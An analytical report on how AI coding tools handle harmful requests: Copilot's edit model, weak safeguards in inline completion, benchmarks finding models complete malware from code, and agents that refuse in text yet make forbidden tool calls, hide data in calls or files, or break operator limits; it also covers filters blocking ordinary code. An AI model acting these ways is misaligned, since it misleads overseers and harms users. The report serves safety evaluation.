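Until recently, Copilot used three models: one for completing code at the cursor, one for nearby edits and one for distant edits. The editor called them in a fixed order, making up to four calls for a single suggestion. The new model does all three jobs, and can revise what the developer has typed as well as continue it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a developer writing a program about feeding penguins began a class name with "Fa". The old system completed it as "FastingPenguin", while the new model replaced it with "Fish".

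The model returns its edits as patches. Each patch names a file and a line, deletes at least one line and may add others. To insert code, the model deletes an existing line and writes it back along with the new code. The deleted line anchors the patch, which made errors in line numbers less common. One response can contain several patches, and an empty response means the model suggests no edit.

Training began with 17,454 examples of correct responses, which taught the model the patch format and basic editing. In 45% of them, the correct response was to make no edit. Microsoft adapted much of this material from data for its earlier models. For the original next edit model, GitHub first tried pull requests, but these leave out the intermediate steps. It then recorded internal volunteers as they edited code. Such recordings probably contain few attempts to write malware, so they would give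 a model little practice in recognising them.

Reinforcement learning came next. In the first phase, the model attempted each task eight times, and a grader marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Training then made an attempt more likely if it scored above a baseline calculated from all the attempts at that task. The grader combined fixed rules with a judge, which was itself a general-purpose reasoning model:

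| Reference response | Model's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | No edit | Pass |
| No edit | An edit | Fail |
| An edit | No edit | Pass if the judge scores the decision to abstain at 0.5 or higher |
| An edit | An edit | Pass if the judge scores the edit at 0.8 or higher and it breaks no rule |

The rules covered matters such as whether the patch was valid and whether code that compiled before the edit still compiled after it. Overall, the grader had to balance correctness, necessity, ordering, validity and completeness. The team suspected that a single judge would do this poorly, so it added narrower graders for particular faults. With one such grader, the reward is

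R = 0 if the narrower grader fails the response; otherwise R = the main grader's mark

A later grader of this kind usually gives no credit to incomplete suggestions, such as the first line of a function without its body when the reference response includes the body.

To choose a version for release, the team first screened candidates on 19 hand-picked cases, then used larger benchmarks and trials by staff. Finally, it ran controlled experiments on Copilot users, measuring how quickly suggestions appeared, how many suggestions users accepted or dismissed, and how many accepted characters were still in the file after 30 seconds and after five minutes. The released system showed suggestions 11% sooner than the previous setup. Characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 3.25%, which was not statistically significant. Dismissals fell by 10.06%, but this was no longer statistically significant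 after correcting for the number of measures tested.

Microsoft doesn't discuss refusals, harmful requests or insecure code anywhere in the report, including the limitations section, which covers the statistics and the sources of the training signal. The model may still have had safety training. Microsoft doesn't name the model it started from, which may already have been trained to refuse, and it names only some of the 14 quality criteria it gave the judge. The judge might also have marked down obvious malware without being told to.

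According to the report, Microsoft chose a model using measures of useful edits, interruptions, speed and cost. None of the measures described counts harmful suggestions. Other research has found that further training can weaken refusal, so even if the starting model had learned to refuse, only a test of the finished model could show how much of that behaviour remained.

### No place for an explanation

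Microsoft doesn't consider what its design means for refusals, so the consequences here and below are inferences. The most direct is that the model has no separate channel for sending the developer a message. If it replied "I can't help with that", the response would contain no file name, line number or deleted line. Such a response is invalid under Microsoft's rules because the editor can't apply it, so the developer would probably see nothing.

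The model could put a refusal in a code comment, but it would then be suggesting that the developer add the refusal to their file. GitHub found that an earlier completion model had learned to earn reward by adding too many comments, so it began to penalise unnecessary ones in training. A comment explaining a refusal might be penalised too. Copilot does complete prose in pull request descriptions, but it uses a general-purpose model there.

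An empty response is the most natural way for this model to decline, because it requires no change to the format and the model has been trained on many examples of it. Microsoft could in principle add harmful contexts to the training examples in which the right response is no edit. However, users could not tell why the model had made no suggestion. On a benchmark of recorded editing situations, the released model made no suggestion 47.1% of the time. A developer with a legitimate purpose would not know that a safeguard had intervened, and a researcher counting refusals could not separate them from other empty responses without comparing similar harmless cases.

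The editor doesn't have this limitation, since it could show a notice outside the file when a filter blocks a suggestion. But the explanation would then come from software separate from the model, and the model's training in polite refusal would contribute nothing to it.

### Little time for a check

The need for speed affects nearly every part of the system. GitHub found that large general-purpose models were accurate but too slow for next edit suggestions, while small ones were fast but not good enough, so it trained its own model. Cheney's *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day* reports that Copilot's average response time for completions was under 200 milliseconds in 2024. GitHub's *Copilot*, a later product announcement, reports that most responses take under 400 milliseconds.

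Microsoft's newer measurements are harder to compare with these, because they come from a load test of an earlier version of the unified model and count the time until the full response arrives. With 16 simultaneous users, the average was 576.8 milliseconds when the editor sent a guess at how the response would begin, and 723.7 milliseconds without the guess. The guess saves time because the model can check text faster than it can write it. The model can reject the guess, so this shouldn't force it into a particular answer.

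A separate safety model that took another 200 milliseconds would add about a third to the faster of those averages. Such delays can matter to users. When Microsoft tried an older form of the guess, suggestions appeared 11.44% later and users accepted 7.87% fewer of them. A different change made suggestions 4.27% slower without significantly affecting acceptance, so users seem to tolerate some small delays. A check on the prompt could also run while the model generates the suggestion, which would use more computing power but might add little or no waiting time.

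Checking the output is more awkward because the editor shows the first part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and reveals the rest as the model writes it. When Microsoft turned this feature off, users accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions. A filter that needs the complete response would have to either hold back the beginning or let the developer see it before deciding whether to block the suggestion. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on training completion models, points out that post-processing can only deal with output the model has already generated. The provider has therefore already used the computing power needed to write any suggestion it blocks.

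When a suggestion is already in the cache, the editor waits 200 milliseconds before showing it, because text that appears too quickly can interrupt typing. Microsoft tried removing the delay but kept it after finding no significant improvement in the quality measures. A fast check could run during this delay without making the tool feel slower.

Some designs save time by avoiding the provider's servers. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes a system that pairs a small model on the developer's machine with a large one in the cloud. The system calls the large model only when the developer's actions suggest that the small model's completion has failed. This reduced use of the large model by an average of 46.3% and improved response times. But many suggestions would then never reach a filter on the provider's servers, so any check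 on them would have to run on the developer's machine.

### Little text to judge

Most suggestions are short. On one of Microsoft's offline benchmarks, the model inserted an average of 58.56 characters per patch, up from 38.04 before the team added longer training examples and the grader for completeness. The average may be different for Copilot users, because this one was measured during the model's development. Some suggestions will be whole functions.

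The line that completes the temperature function above has 63 characters, slightly more than the average patch. A filter given only that line could detect that it converts numbers and keeps them paired with names, but not what the program is for. With so little text, a filter strict enough to block most fragments of a harmful program would also block a lot of ordinary code.

This limitation applies mainly to filters that read only the output. The prompt usually contains the whole current file and recent edits, which may reveal much more about the program's purpose. A filter that reads the prompt too can judge the new line in context. Even then, the purpose may depend on another file or on something the developer hasn't written yet.

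Short suggestions also accumulate. Microsoft's experiments lasted between five days and two weeks, and the team capped each user's total at 35,000 retained characters before calculating averages. That is roughly 600 patches of average length, so the team evidently expected some people to accept a great deal of code. A safeguard that checked each patch separately could find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss a problem in the combined code.

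## Safeguards on inline completion and what tests of them found

Inline completion gives a model little opportunity to refuse, and filters have little text to analyze. Providers still have safeguards on these tools, and a few experiments give some idea of how well completion models resist misuse.

### What GitHub says it does

GitHub's application card for inline suggestions describes several safeguards. The model is limited to predicting the next edit within a defined window, and its output may contain only code edits. The system prompt requires the model to give a fixed refusal when a request may breach GitHub's content policies. Filters look for harmful or offensive content and insecure code, and a separate check looks for matches with public code. The file doesn't change until the developer accepts a suggestion.

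Most of these layers do little to prevent misuse. The narrow task and strict format make it harder to use the tool as a general-purpose chatbot, but a harmful program can be written through code edits like any other. Requiring developers to accept suggestions protects them from code they don't want, but it doesn't stop someone who is trying to write malware. The remaining safeguards are the set refusal and the content filters, and GitHub's card has no figures on how often either works.

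The public-code check mainly concerns licensing. It could in principle stop someone from completing a well-known malicious program whose source code is on GitHub. But the check is optional, and Salva's customer guide, *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, gives its threshold as about 150 characters. The average patch in one of Microsoft's benchmarks had about 59 characters, so a typical suggestion is probably too short to check.

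Salva also describes the filters in more detail, although the guide is undated and appears to predate Copilot's current model. A server between the editor and the model checks each prompt for hate speech, sexual content, violence, self-harm, questions unrelated to software, and attempts to make the model reveal how it works. It then runs the same tests for offensive language and relevance on the response. It also checks the response for obvious bugs, for common vulnerabilities such as SQL injection (a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query), and for email addresses, passwords and similar details. If a response fails, the server shortens or discards it.

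None of these checks specifically targets malicious software. A program that secretly records keystrokes can be free of hate speech and SQL injection flaws, and it is relevant to software development, so it could pass every check Salva describes. GitHub may have other checks that the guide doesn't mention, since the newer card also refers to filters that "discourage misuse", without explaining how.

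GitHub's list of safety evaluations has a similar gap. The card names seven categories:

- hate and unfairness
- sexual content
- violence
- self-harm
- protected material
- jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards)
- code vulnerability

GitHub adapted some of these from Microsoft Foundry, a general platform for building AI applications, which may explain why four of the seven concern offensive or disturbing content. The code vulnerability category covers insecure code, but no category is specifically for malicious software. GitHub may still test for it, since requests for malware could come under jailbreaks, or under the "harmful content" that the company's testers try to elicit when it updates the underlying model or makes major changes to the training data.

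In those tests, GitHub compares the new model's results with those of the current version, and people review any result that has got worse. This is a sensible way to catch a bad update, but it would show no regression if both models readily completed malware.

Google and Amazon publish less specific descriptions. Google checks prompts and responses in products such as Gemini Code Assist against a list of safety attributes "as applicable for each use case", and blocks output it considers harmful. Google's *Gemini Code Assist and responsible AI* also mentions safety filtering. Neither description specifies which attributes apply to suggestions in the editor and which to answers in chat.

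Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for developers, runs on the company's Bedrock service. It inherits Bedrock's controls and has automated abuse detection, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer Documentation*. Amazon was more specific about its earlier completion tool, CodeWhisperer. It said the tool filtered out suggestions that contained toxic phrases or indicated bias, which is again a safeguard against offensive text. The current arrangements may not last long. According to AWS's *Generating inline suggestions with Amazon Q Developer*, the company will end support for Amazon Q's editor plugins in April 2027 and is directing users to a newer product, Kiro.

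### Base and aligned models on the same harmful completions

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on completion. They developed the edit format in which a model copies the code it will change and then writes the replacement, and they tested whether this format would let a completion tool benefit from a chat model's safety training. They used the existing SAL benchmark, which uses code-completion tasks at two levels of difficulty to try to elicit harmful output.

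For each of two model families, they compared a base model using fill-in-the-middle with an aligned model using the edit format. The differences in compliance were very large:

| Model family | Level | Base model, fill-in-the-middle | Aligned model, edit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Direct | 100.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Complex | 97.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 98.2% | 5.5% |
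| DeepSeek-V3 | Complex | 95.4% | 7.1% |

The base models' results are unsurprising, since nobody had trained them to refuse. The aligned models' results show that a model can complete code and still decline most harmful completions, so weak refusal isn't unavoidable in code completion. Zhang and colleagues also report that a safety instruction in the prompt can bring compliance with harmful requests close to zero.

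It is less clear what caused the improvement, because the model and the format changed together. If *C* is the compliance rate, the total difference splits into two parts:

*C*(base, fill-in) − *C*(aligned, edit) = [*C*(base, fill-in) − *C*(aligned, fill-in)] + [*C*(aligned, fill-in) − *C*(aligned, edit)]

The first bracket is the effect of alignment training, and the second is the effect of the format. For Qwen on the direct level, the two add up to 86.2 percentage points. The split between them is unknown because the comparison includes no result for an aligned model using fill-in-the-middle. The format would account for 76.2 points if that model would have complied 90% of the time, but only 6.2 points if it would have complied 20% of the time.

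If alignment explains most of the difference, a provider could start from an aligned model and choose the fastest format, but if the format matters more, an aligned model might lose most of its refusals in a fill-in-the-middle product. The edit format keeps the chat template in which the model learned to refuse. But the aligned models in the 2026 study of prompt templates still avoided harmful answers in most cases without the template. That suggests alignment accounts for a good part of the difference, although the study used ordinary harmful requests, not code completion.

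Zhang and colleagues had already used ordinary-language prompts to ask the same chat models for code completions when they measured completion quality. Running the safety test with those prompts would show how much the edit format contributes to a given model's results.

Failures that aren't refusals can also lower the compliance rate. If an aligned model tried to help but produced an unusable edit, the attack might not count as successful. This probably explains little of DeepSeek's result, since the aligned model completes code in the edit format almost as well as the base model does with fill-in-the-middle. It could explain more of Qwen's, because the aligned Qwen model is noticeably worse at completion.

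Zhang and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot produced harmful output in nearly every test, a result that appears to come from an earlier study. Microsoft has since replaced the model behind Copilot's suggestions, so the result is out of date. There seems to be no public retest showing whether the new model does better.

### What it costs to use an aligned model

Completion tools don't simply use aligned models, which are much safer, partly because of speed and partly because completion performance drops, by up to 59% according to Zhang and colleagues. That figure matches the result for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on CrossCodeEval, a test of completing code that depends on other files. The base model reproduced the missing code exactly in 57.1% of cases, compared with 23.4% for the chat version with ordinary-language prompts.

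The edit format raised the chat version's score to 44.4%, recovering about 62% of the loss. For DeepSeek-V3, it recovered about 75%. A Qwen model that the researchers trained specifically on the edit format reached 57.6%, slightly above the base model, and took about as long to respond as a model of the same size using fill-in-the-middle.

The best completion score and the good safety result come from different models. The researchers trained the model with the best completion score from the base version of Qwen, using 20,000 examples of the edit format, 60,000 general programming instructions and only 100 safety examples. They tested safety on the standard chat version, which scores 44.4% on completion. The specially trained model may also refuse well, but the published comparison doesn't include it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a single Qwen model can have both the base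 model's accuracy and the chat model's refusals.

The loss in performance also depends on how it is measured. CrossCodeEval rewards a model for reproducing the original code exactly, so it penalises different code that works just as well. On ExecRepoBench, which runs the completed code, the Qwen chat model passed 43.6% of tests with ordinary-language prompts, while its base version passed 25.7% with fill-in-the-middle. DeepSeek's chat model scored about the same as its base version on this benchmark, and the edit format raised the chat model's score from 35.6% to 61.8%.

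Some models do badly with the edit format. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 43.8% on CrossCodeEval with ordinary-language prompts but only 6.8% with the edit format, largely because the Gemini models often failed to copy the existing code correctly. Very small models also do badly with it. After training on the edit format, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters averaged 25.3% on another completion benchmark, compared with 35.0% for its base version using fill-in-the-middle. This could be a problem for tools that run a small model on the developer's own machine. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested their models only on recorded tasks, not with real users in an editor.

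### Requests in words and tasks that start from code

A model may refuse to write malware on request but help to finish malware that already exists. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. On average, the models refused 40.36% of requests written in natural language, but only 11.52% of tasks that started from malicious code. All eleven refused less often on the code tasks. GPT-4, for example, refused 53.9% of the natural-language requests and 8.9% of the code tasks.

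The researchers built the code tasks from real malicious programs on GitHub. In most of the completion tasks, they removed a section of a program, added a comment describing what belonged there and asked the model to fill the gap. The missing section averaged 3.8 lines, fairly close to the size of an inline suggestion. In the translation tasks, the model had to rewrite a complete program in another programming language.

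| Task | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request that openly names something malicious | 80 | 60.80% |
| Request that only describes what the code does | 102 | 28.43% |
| Request combined with a known jailbreak | 100 | 36.18% |
| Complete malicious code | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translate malicious code | 91 | 7.29% |

The 40.36% average includes requests that openly name something malicious, which are the easiest to recognise. The gap shrinks from about 29 points to 13 when code completion is compared with requests that only describe what the code does. Neither comparison is exact, because the tasks didn't use matched pairs of requests and programs. The researchers did make sure that enough of each program remained to show its malicious purpose.

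Chen and colleagues counted any completion of a malicious program as harmful, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a harmless line can make a harmful program work. But meeting this standard is harder than refusing a request for a keystroke recorder, because the model has to infer what the surrounding program is for and then refuse to write a few lines that would be acceptable elsewhere.

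The refusal counts look fairly reliable. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 269. GPT-4 had recognised all 60 refusals in the sample and mislabelled five other answers as refusals. It was much worse at identifying irrelevant or meaningless answers, but those errors have little effect on the refusal rate.

The results suggest that developers of completion tools should expect weaker refusal, but the tests didn't measure refusal in any completion product. The researchers used models trained to follow instructions and gave each one a written instruction in its normal chat format. An inline tool usually has no such instruction, which might make refusal even rarer. But a product may have filters and a system prompt that the tests left out, and the newest model in the study dates from 2024. Because these differences could change the refusal rate in opposite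 directions, we can't reliably adjust 15.36% into an estimate for a current tool.

Giving a model code instead of ordinary language doesn't always make it refuse less. In RedCode, a test of agents that carry out risky operations, agents rejected instructions in ordinary language less often than the same kind of instruction in code, according to Young and Moody. Running a dangerous command is a different task from completing a program, and the effect of a short command may be clearer than that of a missing function. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole RMCBench gap to models overlooking harm in code.

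### Offensive words inside code

Programs also contain language meant for people, mainly in comments and identifiers (the names of variables and functions). A program can therefore be offensive without doing anything harmful. For example, *Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) points out that the Linux kernel had a function called `d_genocide()` until its developers renamed it in version 6.19.

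Tan and colleagues took two standard sets of short programming problems and added an instruction to name part of each program with an extremely offensive word. They wanted the models to solve the problem without using the word. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest of the six models, produced correct code about 95% of the time, but its code was both correct and free of the word only about 20% of the time. This model reasons before it answers, so reasoning alone wasn't enough to prevent the failures.

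Adding a short safety instruction raised the share of correct and clean code to about 44%. A longer method has the model write a brief check for harmful language and then a summary of the task before it writes any code. This method reached 89.5% on one set of problems and 83.8% on the other. It would be hard to use for inline completion, because developers expect a suggestion within a fraction of a second and the model may return only edits. It also needed 4.4 times as many input tokens on the first set of problems.

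The researchers' scoring system is a poor fit for inline completion too. When a model produces some usable code and either avoids the offensive word or warns about it, its score is

score = *U* × (2.5*S* + 1.5*W*)

*U* is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0.5 if it doesn't. *S* is 1 if the code avoids the word, and *W* is 1 if the model gives a warning. A chat assistant can score 4 by writing correct, clean code and explaining the change. An inline model that may return only code has nowhere to put the warning, so its highest possible score is 2.5.

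The experiment also differs from ordinary completion because the model is instructed to use the offensive word. In an editor, the word is more likely to be in the file already. GitHub acknowledges that its tool for completing pull request descriptions may repeat offensive terms from the changes or commit messages. In code, copying the word may even be necessary. Before the Linux developers renamed `d_genocide()`, a completion tool that blocked the name could not have completed a correct call to the function.

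### Filters that block legitimate code

The simplest way to keep offensive language out of completions is to block certain words, as Copilot did early on. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a coded list of 1,170 words in Copilot. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list was meant to stop Copilot from responding to offensive terms or producing them, but it also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment more than to protect users.

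Words like these appear in plenty of ordinary software. A shipping form needs a list of countries, and a program that analyses elections needs the names of political positions. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, users reported that completions stopped in code containing "gender" or "sex". One user worked in fashion, where gender and age are basic categories in the data. The user who started the discussion reported the behaviour as a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented.

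These reports don't establish how common the problem was or whether it still exists. They do show that blocking something without a message is awkward in an inline tool. The users in the discussion had to notice for themselves that suggestions stopped when certain words were present.

Chat users at least receive a message when the assistant refuses, so they can complain about the refusal. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* describes a developer who asked Copilot about the difference between two labels used in software tests. Copilot refused to answer, citing "Responsible AI policies", and didn't explain what was wrong with the question. The developer's complaint became the open issue with the most votes on Microsoft's feedback site for Visual Studio.

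None of these sources gives a rate of wrongly blocked completions, the equivalent of a chat assistant's false refusal rate. GitHub could calculate one by running its filters on a large sample of ordinary code and checking what they block. Its usual product measures are less suitable. Developers can't dismiss suggestions that never appear, so an overactive filter might even lower the dismissal rate. GitHub also tracks how often the tool shows a suggestion, which would reveal a filter that blocked a great deal of code, but probably not one that blocked suggestions only in files about gender.

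## Coding agents and refusal when the model edits files and runs commands

Unlike an inline completion tool, which has almost no way to express a refusal, a coding agent starts from a written request and can finish with a written message. But it does most of its work in between, editing files and running commands, and a model that has learned to refuse in conversation may not refuse during those steps.

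### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a program shows the wrong date to users in Japan. The harness sends the model this goal, standing instructions and a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model may write a short plan before it writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives details such as which file to open. The model can't open the file itself, so the harness reads the call, checks whether the agent has permission, runs the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

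The model chooses its next step from everything that has happened so far. It might find the function that formats dates, change a line, run the tests, read an error message and correct the change. If *c* is the text the model receives at a given step, then

*c*(next step) = *c*(this step) + tool call + result

The agent's loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool or reaches the harness's step limit. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) point out in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* that tool results enter the prompt as factual context for later decisions. After twenty steps, the developer's one-sentence request may be a tiny part of the prompt.

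### What the loop changes for a safeguard

In chat, the user receives only the reply, so a filter applied to the reply covers everything. An agent can put harmful content in a file and reply only that it has finished. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes such a case from Anthropic's safety tests. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when the same model worked only in text. It concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective when the model operated software through a graphical interface. Coding agents mostly work through files and a terminal, so the finding may not apply to them in full, but they can also write harmful content to a file and leave it out of the reply.

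The tool call can also contain information that the reply leaves out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a study of agents with access to business records, reports cases where GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the real values in its tool calls, so a filter that checked only the reply would have missed them.

Refusal is also harder when a task is spread over many steps. When a user asks a chat model for a complete harmful program, the user states the purpose in one request and the model decides once whether to answer. An agent can stop at any step, but each step is often as ordinary as renaming a variable or installing a package, and so gives it less reason to stop. As the task continues, more of the text the agent is working from is its own earlier output. Research on chat refusals suggests that models tend to stay consistent with what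 they have already written. If so, a late refusal could be less likely.

A chat assistant's instructions for deleting a database have no effect until a person follows them, but a coding agent can run the command itself. An apology in the agent's final message doesn't restore the data, so the timing of a refusal matters much more than it does in chat. Tests also have to record what the agent did, because its own account may be misleading.

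### Harmful software requests without tools

In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested how 70 models answer harmful software requests when they can only reply in text. Of their 509 handwritten prompts, which they named Hammurabi's Code, 155 concern malware, 189 concern unfair or dangerous uses such as biased programs and cyberattacks, and 165 concern copyright.

The researchers sorted the replies into refusals, harmless information, answers with a warning and direct answers. They counted the last two as harmful, reasoning that a user can ignore a warning. A model could therefore do well by giving harmless information instead of refusing. Google's Gemma 2 models mostly did this.

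Three of the researchers independently labelled 1,000 replies and agreed almost perfectly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.95. A classifier trained on these labels labelled the remaining replies. It agreed somewhat less closely with the human labels, with a kappa of about 0.82.

The models differed widely. They most often refused malware prompts or answered them with warnings, but they answered close to half of the prompts about remote access tools. The many legitimate uses of these tools may have made the harmful requests look more acceptable. Specialised coding models were no safer than the rest. When the researchers ranked all 70 models from fewest direct answers to most, the three coding models came 20th, 49th and 62nd.

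Larger models gave fewer direct answers, but the correlation was only −0.27, which means size accounts for about 7% of the variation between models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that companies able to train large models can also afford more safety work, which would produce the same pattern even if size had no effect.

These results are a useful baseline for chat, but they have limits. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens. They also counted a reply as harmless when an external filter had cut it off, so a model's good result may be partly due to its provider's filter. And they measured whether models were willing to help, regardless of whether the code worked. They caution that the results may not carry over to code completion.

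### RedCode and the difference a harness makes

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that could act on a request. The larger of the benchmark's two parts asks an agent to carry out risky operations, such as deleting an important system file. It has 30 Python programs for each of 25 kinds of risk, 750 in all, and translations of 600 of them into Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. Each program appears as code, as a short summary and as a detailed description in ordinary language, which makes 4,050 test cases.

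Nineteen agents, each combining a model with one of three harnesses, ran the cases in isolated environments. A script then checked the results, such as whether a file the agent was told to delete was still there. This let the researchers distinguish an agent that refused from one that tried and failed, which the agent's own account of its work might not make clear.

Agents rejected dangerous operations on files and the operating system more often than other risky tasks. They were least likely to reject code with technical flaws, such as a program that fails to handle an unexpected value. But many users would want an agent to run a program with an ordinary bug and report the problem rather than refuse. The overall rejection rate covers both misuse and insecure code, so a low rate doesn't mean that agents readily accept malicious requests.

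In RedCode's 4,050 execution cases, agents rejected code more often than ordinary-language descriptions, though later papers give conflicting accounts of this result. Guo and colleagues highlight a comparison by format that uses GPT-4 in the ReAct harness, which has the model reason before each action. They suggest that a description seems less risky because the agent still has to interpret it and write the code. Among code inputs, the agent rejected Python more often than Bash.

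The confusion probably comes from the second part, which contains 160 requests to write malware. Each request is written as code, with the start of a function and a description of what it should do. Guo and colleagues found that models rarely refused requests in this format, even models that normally reject requests for malware in ordinary language. They suggest that safety training covers code less well. But they compared their results with other benchmarks, not with ordinary-language versions of the same 160 requests. The execution result is therefore better evidence about format, although it concerns running risky code and offers little evidence about writing malware.

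The malware requests do allow a more direct comparison between a model on its own and the same model in an agent harness:

| Model | Refusal rate on its own | Refusal rate as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% |
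| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 11.3% | 1.3% |

All nine models refused less often as agents. The average refusal rate fell from about 43% to 30%, but GPT-3.5 accounts for half of the drop. Without it, the average fell by about seven points. GPT-4o refused two fewer requests out of 160.

The harness in this experiment also let a model revise its code several times, using a compiler and feedback from the judge that scored it. A model therefore had to keep refusing across attempts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of having tools. JAWS-Bench also found higher attack success in an agent harness, about 1.6 times the rate with plain prompts, according to Young and Moody.

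Agents also tended to write more complete malicious code than the same models on their own. Guo and colleagues submitted the code to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and it flagged even the GPT-4 agent's code in only 5.6% of cases. They infer that the code was much less malicious than human-written malware. That may be right, but antivirus products can also miss unfamiliar programs, so a low detection rate is weak evidence that the code was harmless.

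All of these models are now old, but the finding that an agent's refusal rate depends on both the model and the harness is more durable. The same CodeLlama model behaved differently in three harnesses, and the safest one had protections written into its software. Guo and colleagues also found the lowest rejection rates in two models that developers had fine-tuned for agent tasks, another sign that further training can weaken refusal.

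### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse in its reply and still make the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often this happens. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six fields such as medicine, finance and computer systems management. Some requests were for data that the model's role did not permit it to access. Most of these used known techniques for getting past safeguards, and the rest were straightforward. The researchers varied the instructions and repeated each test, producing 17,420 usable runs.

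The researchers recorded both refusals and harmful actions for every run, because separate rates wouldn't have shown how often the two occurred together. If a share *r* of runs contains a refusal and a share *h* contains a harmful action, the share containing both can be anything from max(0, *r* + *h* − 1) to min(*r*, *h*). With rates of 40% and 50%, for example, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 40%. The researchers counted the runs in which a model refused and revealed no personal data in its reply but had attempted a forbidden call.

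Even when the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorised, the researchers found 219 such cases, with some in every model. That is about 5% of the roughly 4,500 forbidden requests in that condition. The contradiction was much more common in GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged the use of tools:

P(forbidden call | written refusal) = 211 / 266 = 79.3%

The figure for Claude under the same prompt was 7.2%. A written refusal was therefore fairly good evidence that Claude had not tried the action, but very poor evidence that GPT-5.2 had not.

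Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem. The researchers scored the final reply, which came after all the tool calls, so a model could retrieve a record, recognise that it was sensitive and then decline to pass it on. Such a late refusal still prevents some harm if the tool only reads data, but it may prevent none if the tool sends or deletes data.

The instructions had a large effect on whether models attempted forbidden calls at all:

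| Model | No forbidden call, standard prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, prompt encouraging tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

DeepSeek's odd result occurred because the model used tools less when the prompt encouraged it to use them. The researchers could not explain why.

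Cartagena and Teixeira also attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools. Under the standard prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, the safe share fell to between 11% and 24% for all six models. This adjustment seems unfair to Claude, because if runs usually become unsafe when an agent calls the available tools, then an agent refuses by not calling them, and excluding runs without calls removes most of the successful refusals. Telling good judgement from passivity would require knowing how readily Claude used tools for permitted requests. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with such requests, but a model that never used tools would get the same result.

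The tasks involve business records rather than programming. The field closest to a coding agent's work is managing computer systems, where models avoided forbidden calls in only 21% of runs on average under the standard prompt. Claude avoided them in 49% of runs there, compared with 98% for personnel records. In one run, Claude recognised in its reasoning an attempt to get around its safeguards, but still requested production passwords on the theory that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the request was allowed. The controls blocked it. An automated classifier labelled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where the model recognised a risk and acted anyway, although the classifier relied on keywords and its error rate is unknown.

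Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, each with and without tools, which looks like a cleaner test. They asked the models to make transfers in a simulated bank that limited each transaction to $1,000 and prohibited splitting payments to avoid the limit. Their 1,500 runs covered plain requests and four kinds of added pressure, including ambiguous wording and claims of authority. None of the users was trying to misuse the system, so the experiment tests whether agents follow an operator's rules.

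With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. It never broke them in text-only runs. Mistral with tools broke no rules on plain requests but broke them in 76% of ambiguous ones. In text-only runs, Mistral gave advice that violated the policy up to 18% of the time, although the abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools. Under emergency pressure, Mistral's violation rate was 18% both with and without tools.

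The paper attributes the difference to tool access, but the model couldn't make transfers without tools, so the researchers scored its advice in that condition and its actions in the other. A model might also explain a limit correctly and then misapply it when choosing amounts. The experiment is convincing evidence that a good text-only score doesn't guarantee compliant actions, but weaker evidence that tools themselves make a model more willing to break rules.

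Another of its results may be an artefact of the test environment, which blocked violations in half of the runs. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. If attempts were equally common in blocked and unblocked runs, blocking alone would reduce the completed share of all runs to 82% / 2 = 41%. Yu and colleagues cite the gap as evidence that measuring only completed harm misses many attempts, which is still a sound point.

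### What Anthropic's tests of coding agents found

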